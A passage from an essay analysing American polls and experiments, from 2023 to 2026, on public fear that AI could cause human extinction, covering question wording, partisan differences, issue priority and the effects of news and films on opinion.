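| November 2023 | 43% | The Bletchley summit |
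| November to December 2024 | 36% | The veto of California's bill |
| March 2025 | 37% | The Paris summit |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* |
| March to April 2026 | 45% | (The summer's break-ins had not yet happened) |

Small changes between the polls could be due to chance. YouGov (2026) had 1,099 respondents and a margin of error of almost 4 points, and most of the other polls were about as large. But Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a fall in worry to 36 percent, which is too large to be due to chance, as is the recovery since. YouGov (2025) recorded most of that recovery within about three months. Worry was lowest when governments were losing interest in AI catastrophe and rose when debate about it revived, which fits the idea that people respond to what they hear. Six poll results can't prove this, and people were also using AI more themselves, which could have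 changed their views too.

Critics of the first poll complained that an earlier question, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had put the idea into people's heads. A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll that moved that question to the end, asked about eight other threats, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. One in ten gave that answer, but the total was again 46 percent.

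Using AI does not seem to make people less worried about extinction. In the second poll, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this, since 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 or over. But older people were warier of AI in general. In April 2026, 53 percent of them said they were concerned about advances in AI, compared with 39 percent of the under-30s. Young adults' general concern has also kept rising, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), though much of it is about jobs.

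### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI could end humanity, at 42 and 45 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

Conservatives' views had therefore hardly changed, and the whole gap came from a change in liberals' views. So conservatives probably hadn't just adopted President Trump's view that the fear is a hoax, although he had only just begun to say so. Perhaps liberals came to distrust a technology that his administration was promoting. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gives this some support. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in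 AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, while overall public confidence in AI had barely changed.

The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In a poll for Politico the same month, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60 percent of Trump's voters, although Trump dismisses the danger. The parties are closer still on policy. Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

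### Why polls find anything from 27 to 73 percent

In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The percentages fell between these two in a Yahoo poll covered in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) and the Politico poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

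| Poll | Date | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | 23 to 27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | It is somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
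| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

Much of the range comes from the wording. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone could honestly tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, tell Politico that the risk is moderate or even significant, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Two of the polls would count her among the worried and one would not. The Politico poll produces a similar range on its own. Seventeen percent of its respondents thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, so a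 headline could give the figure as 17, 37 or 63 percent, depending on which answers it counted.

Wording does not fully explain the differences between polls, because even those that used the word "likely" got very different results. The figure was 53 percent in Yahoo's poll, 44 percent in the second YouGov poll of April 2023, and 27 percent in The Argument's. The Argument asked only registered voters, who tend to be older than other adults. Yahoo's respondents also judged a series of dramatic statements about AI, and a majority called each one likely, even though some of the statements were hard to reconcile. Some people may have agreed out of habit.

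Polls also differ in how easily people can decline to answer. In April 2026, 18 percent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure" on extinction, while only about 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer. Without the undecided, YouGov's 45 percent would be about 54. The remaining gap of 19 points could come from Quinnipiac's milder wording, since something can "potentially threaten" survival without ending it, or from the events of that September. We can't tell how much each contributed, so the table doesn't establish that fear rose from 27 to 73 percent.

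Some of the 73 percent may have been expressing a general dislike of AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning survival, 80 percent were concerned and 38 percent were very concerned. The share who were very concerned about a threat to human survival in September was also 38 percent.

### What people think might happen

Concern about extinction can come from fear of human misuse as well as fear of an AI takeover. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Somebody who fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus belongs with the 52 percent. That fear may be justified, but it is different from the one Hinton or Yudkowsky describes. People can have both fears, and in CBS News' *Will AI harm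 humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The public also seems to doubt the first step of MIRI's argument, that AI will not stop at the human level. In April 2026, YouGov asked how well AI performs various tasks compared with professionals, and how well it will in ten years. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better.

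| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Taken at face value, the answers mean Americans expect ten more years of work on AI to make little difference to most of these tasks. Some people may have repeated their first answers to get through a long survey. Over half thought AI was already more intelligent than people or eventually would be, but they apparently did not expect this to affect ordinary work much by 2036.

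The public's forecasts were among the least accurate in Todd's review of recent forecasts, so these expectations may well be too low. But if people mean what they told YouGov, many Americans are worried about AI without expecting the rapid progress that most worries researchers. A politician who cited the 73 percent to argue for a ban on superintelligence would then be speaking partly for people who don't expect it soon and mainly want to stop criminals.

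### Likely, but not a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, about 2 percent did both. So roughly one in 14 voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of the other voters. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter ranked it as a top issue.

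One explanation is that many people do not hold the belief very firmly. In the Yahoo poll, 61 percent thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24 percent must have called both likely. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, and a person might think each has a fair chance, but few people with a settled view would call both likely.

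People answer other questions about the end of the world just as loosely. In April 2023, 18 percent of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, though presumably few of them acted on that belief. A quarter were concerned about extinction through an alien invasion. And 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. Some people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction probably mean little more than that they dislike where AI is going.

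A second explanation is that people feel they can do nothing about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) reports that only 27 percent trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. If people also believe, as many newspapers implied, that nobody can stop AI, they may see no point in voting on it. This explanation is plausible but nearly untested, because none of these polls asked people whether they thought their vote could make a difference.

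The third explanation, that other worries feel closer, has better support. In April 2026, 61 percent of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Among YouGov's respondents, 63 percent were very concerned about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio), 54 percent about the loss of privacy and 45 percent about lost jobs, compared with 18 percent about the end of the human race. Voters can also choose only two top issues, and AI has to compete with rent, health care and wars. Someone who thinks extinction is likely in two hundred years could sensibly leave it off the list.

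Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. He compares the issue to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI important to voters. The same poll provides some evidence for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already had the most effect.

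The summer of 2026 was a small test of this theory, and opinion changed little. In September, after the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. But the break-ins had not affected most people's daily lives, and the question was not about extinction. The Argument's poll came three months before Coxon's post, so more than 6 percent of voters may now rank AI as a top issue.

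The title of Jain's article goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care", because people can leave a subject out of their top two and still want the government to act on it. In April 2026, 75 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, and in September 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support for stopping AI altogether again depends on the options offered. When Politico offered only a pause or continued development, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down.

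The Politico poll also asked whether AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. About half of Americans thought they do, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful. Since so few people trust those leaders, a fair number must think they are sincere but still not trust them with the technology, which is roughly Coxon's position.

### Testing articles and videos

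Polls can show that opinion changed after a burst of news, but to find out whether the news changed it, researchers have to show people coverage and measure how their views shift. In early 2023 Alexia Georgiadis tested this for the Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group behind *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. She recruited 500 American and Dutch participants online, in ten groups of 50. Each group saw a news article or a video, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warnings or a short Vox explainer. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had more effect than articles.

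Georgiadis also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause extinction. Afterwards, an average of 40 percent ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item.

The experiment had no control group. Everyone answered the same questions twice within a few minutes, with a warning about AI in between, and some surely guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A reader also pointed out that people on Prolific, the recruitment site, are unusually liberal and educated. The direction of the result is believable, because Hoes and Gilardi, who did have a control group, also found that their headlines raised ratings of existential danger. But the size of the increase is doubtful. The researchers described the change as greater "awareness", which implies that the higher estimate is more accurate.

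For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student named Johanna ran a better-designed test of different tones, randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control group. One article emphasised the danger, another emphasised promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

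The frightening article raised readers' sense of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk the highest score on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who gave the lowest score was a third of the control group's. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, which partly offset its effect.

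All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI the way the government regulates medicines. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. If the result holds up, campaigners would do better with different articles depending on whether they want to make people afraid or win support for a new agency.

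Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory noted that it used only one article of each tone, so a well-chosen example or a clumsy paragraph could account for some of the differences.

A single sentence has much less effect than an article. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned the technology leaders who had called for the pause and the "profound risks" they feared, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' case. With about 330 people for each version, differences that small could be due to chance.

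### Do films matter?

There is little evidence on how much films contribute to the fear of AI, though many people have dismissed that fear as something out of a film. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is consistent with films making people afraid, but people who already dislike armed robots may see such films differently or remember them better. The study was also about weapons that armies are developing now, so it provides little evidence about fear of superintelligence.

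In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) addressed part of this problem by surveying the same Americans more than once in 2020 and tracking how their support for AI changed. When asked to describe AI in their own words, some people called it social progress and others a Pandora's box, a technology that might run out of control. Some mentioned science fiction. People who followed technology news were more likely to use both descriptions, as one would expect if people get their frames from the news, which contained both at the time.

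Following technology news also predicted changes in support for AI. Watching science fiction predicted them only in combination with other factors, such as how much technology news a person followed. A film may therefore mean different things to viewers depending on what else they have heard about AI. Even this design cannot rule out that something else, such as a new job, changed both people's habits and their opinions.

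Bingaman and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2021. They gave people a description of AI as either progress or a Pandora's box, along with pictures of either friendly robots or menacing machines like Skynet. Support for AI was highest among people who saw the progress description with friendly robots, and lowest among those who saw the Pandora's box description with menacing machines. This is some evidence that the Terminator pictures newspapers used for so long, which annoyed researchers, also reduced public support for AI. But the study measured support for AI in general, and people can become more hostile to AI without coming to believe that it will kill everyone.

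None of these experiments showed how long the effects last. Georgiadis did not question her participants again, and Johanna reported no follow-up. The Existential Risk Observatory relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. The closest thing to a long-term test is YouGov's repeated poll question, on which concern fell by ten points in the 20 months after the first poll, even though AI kept improving.
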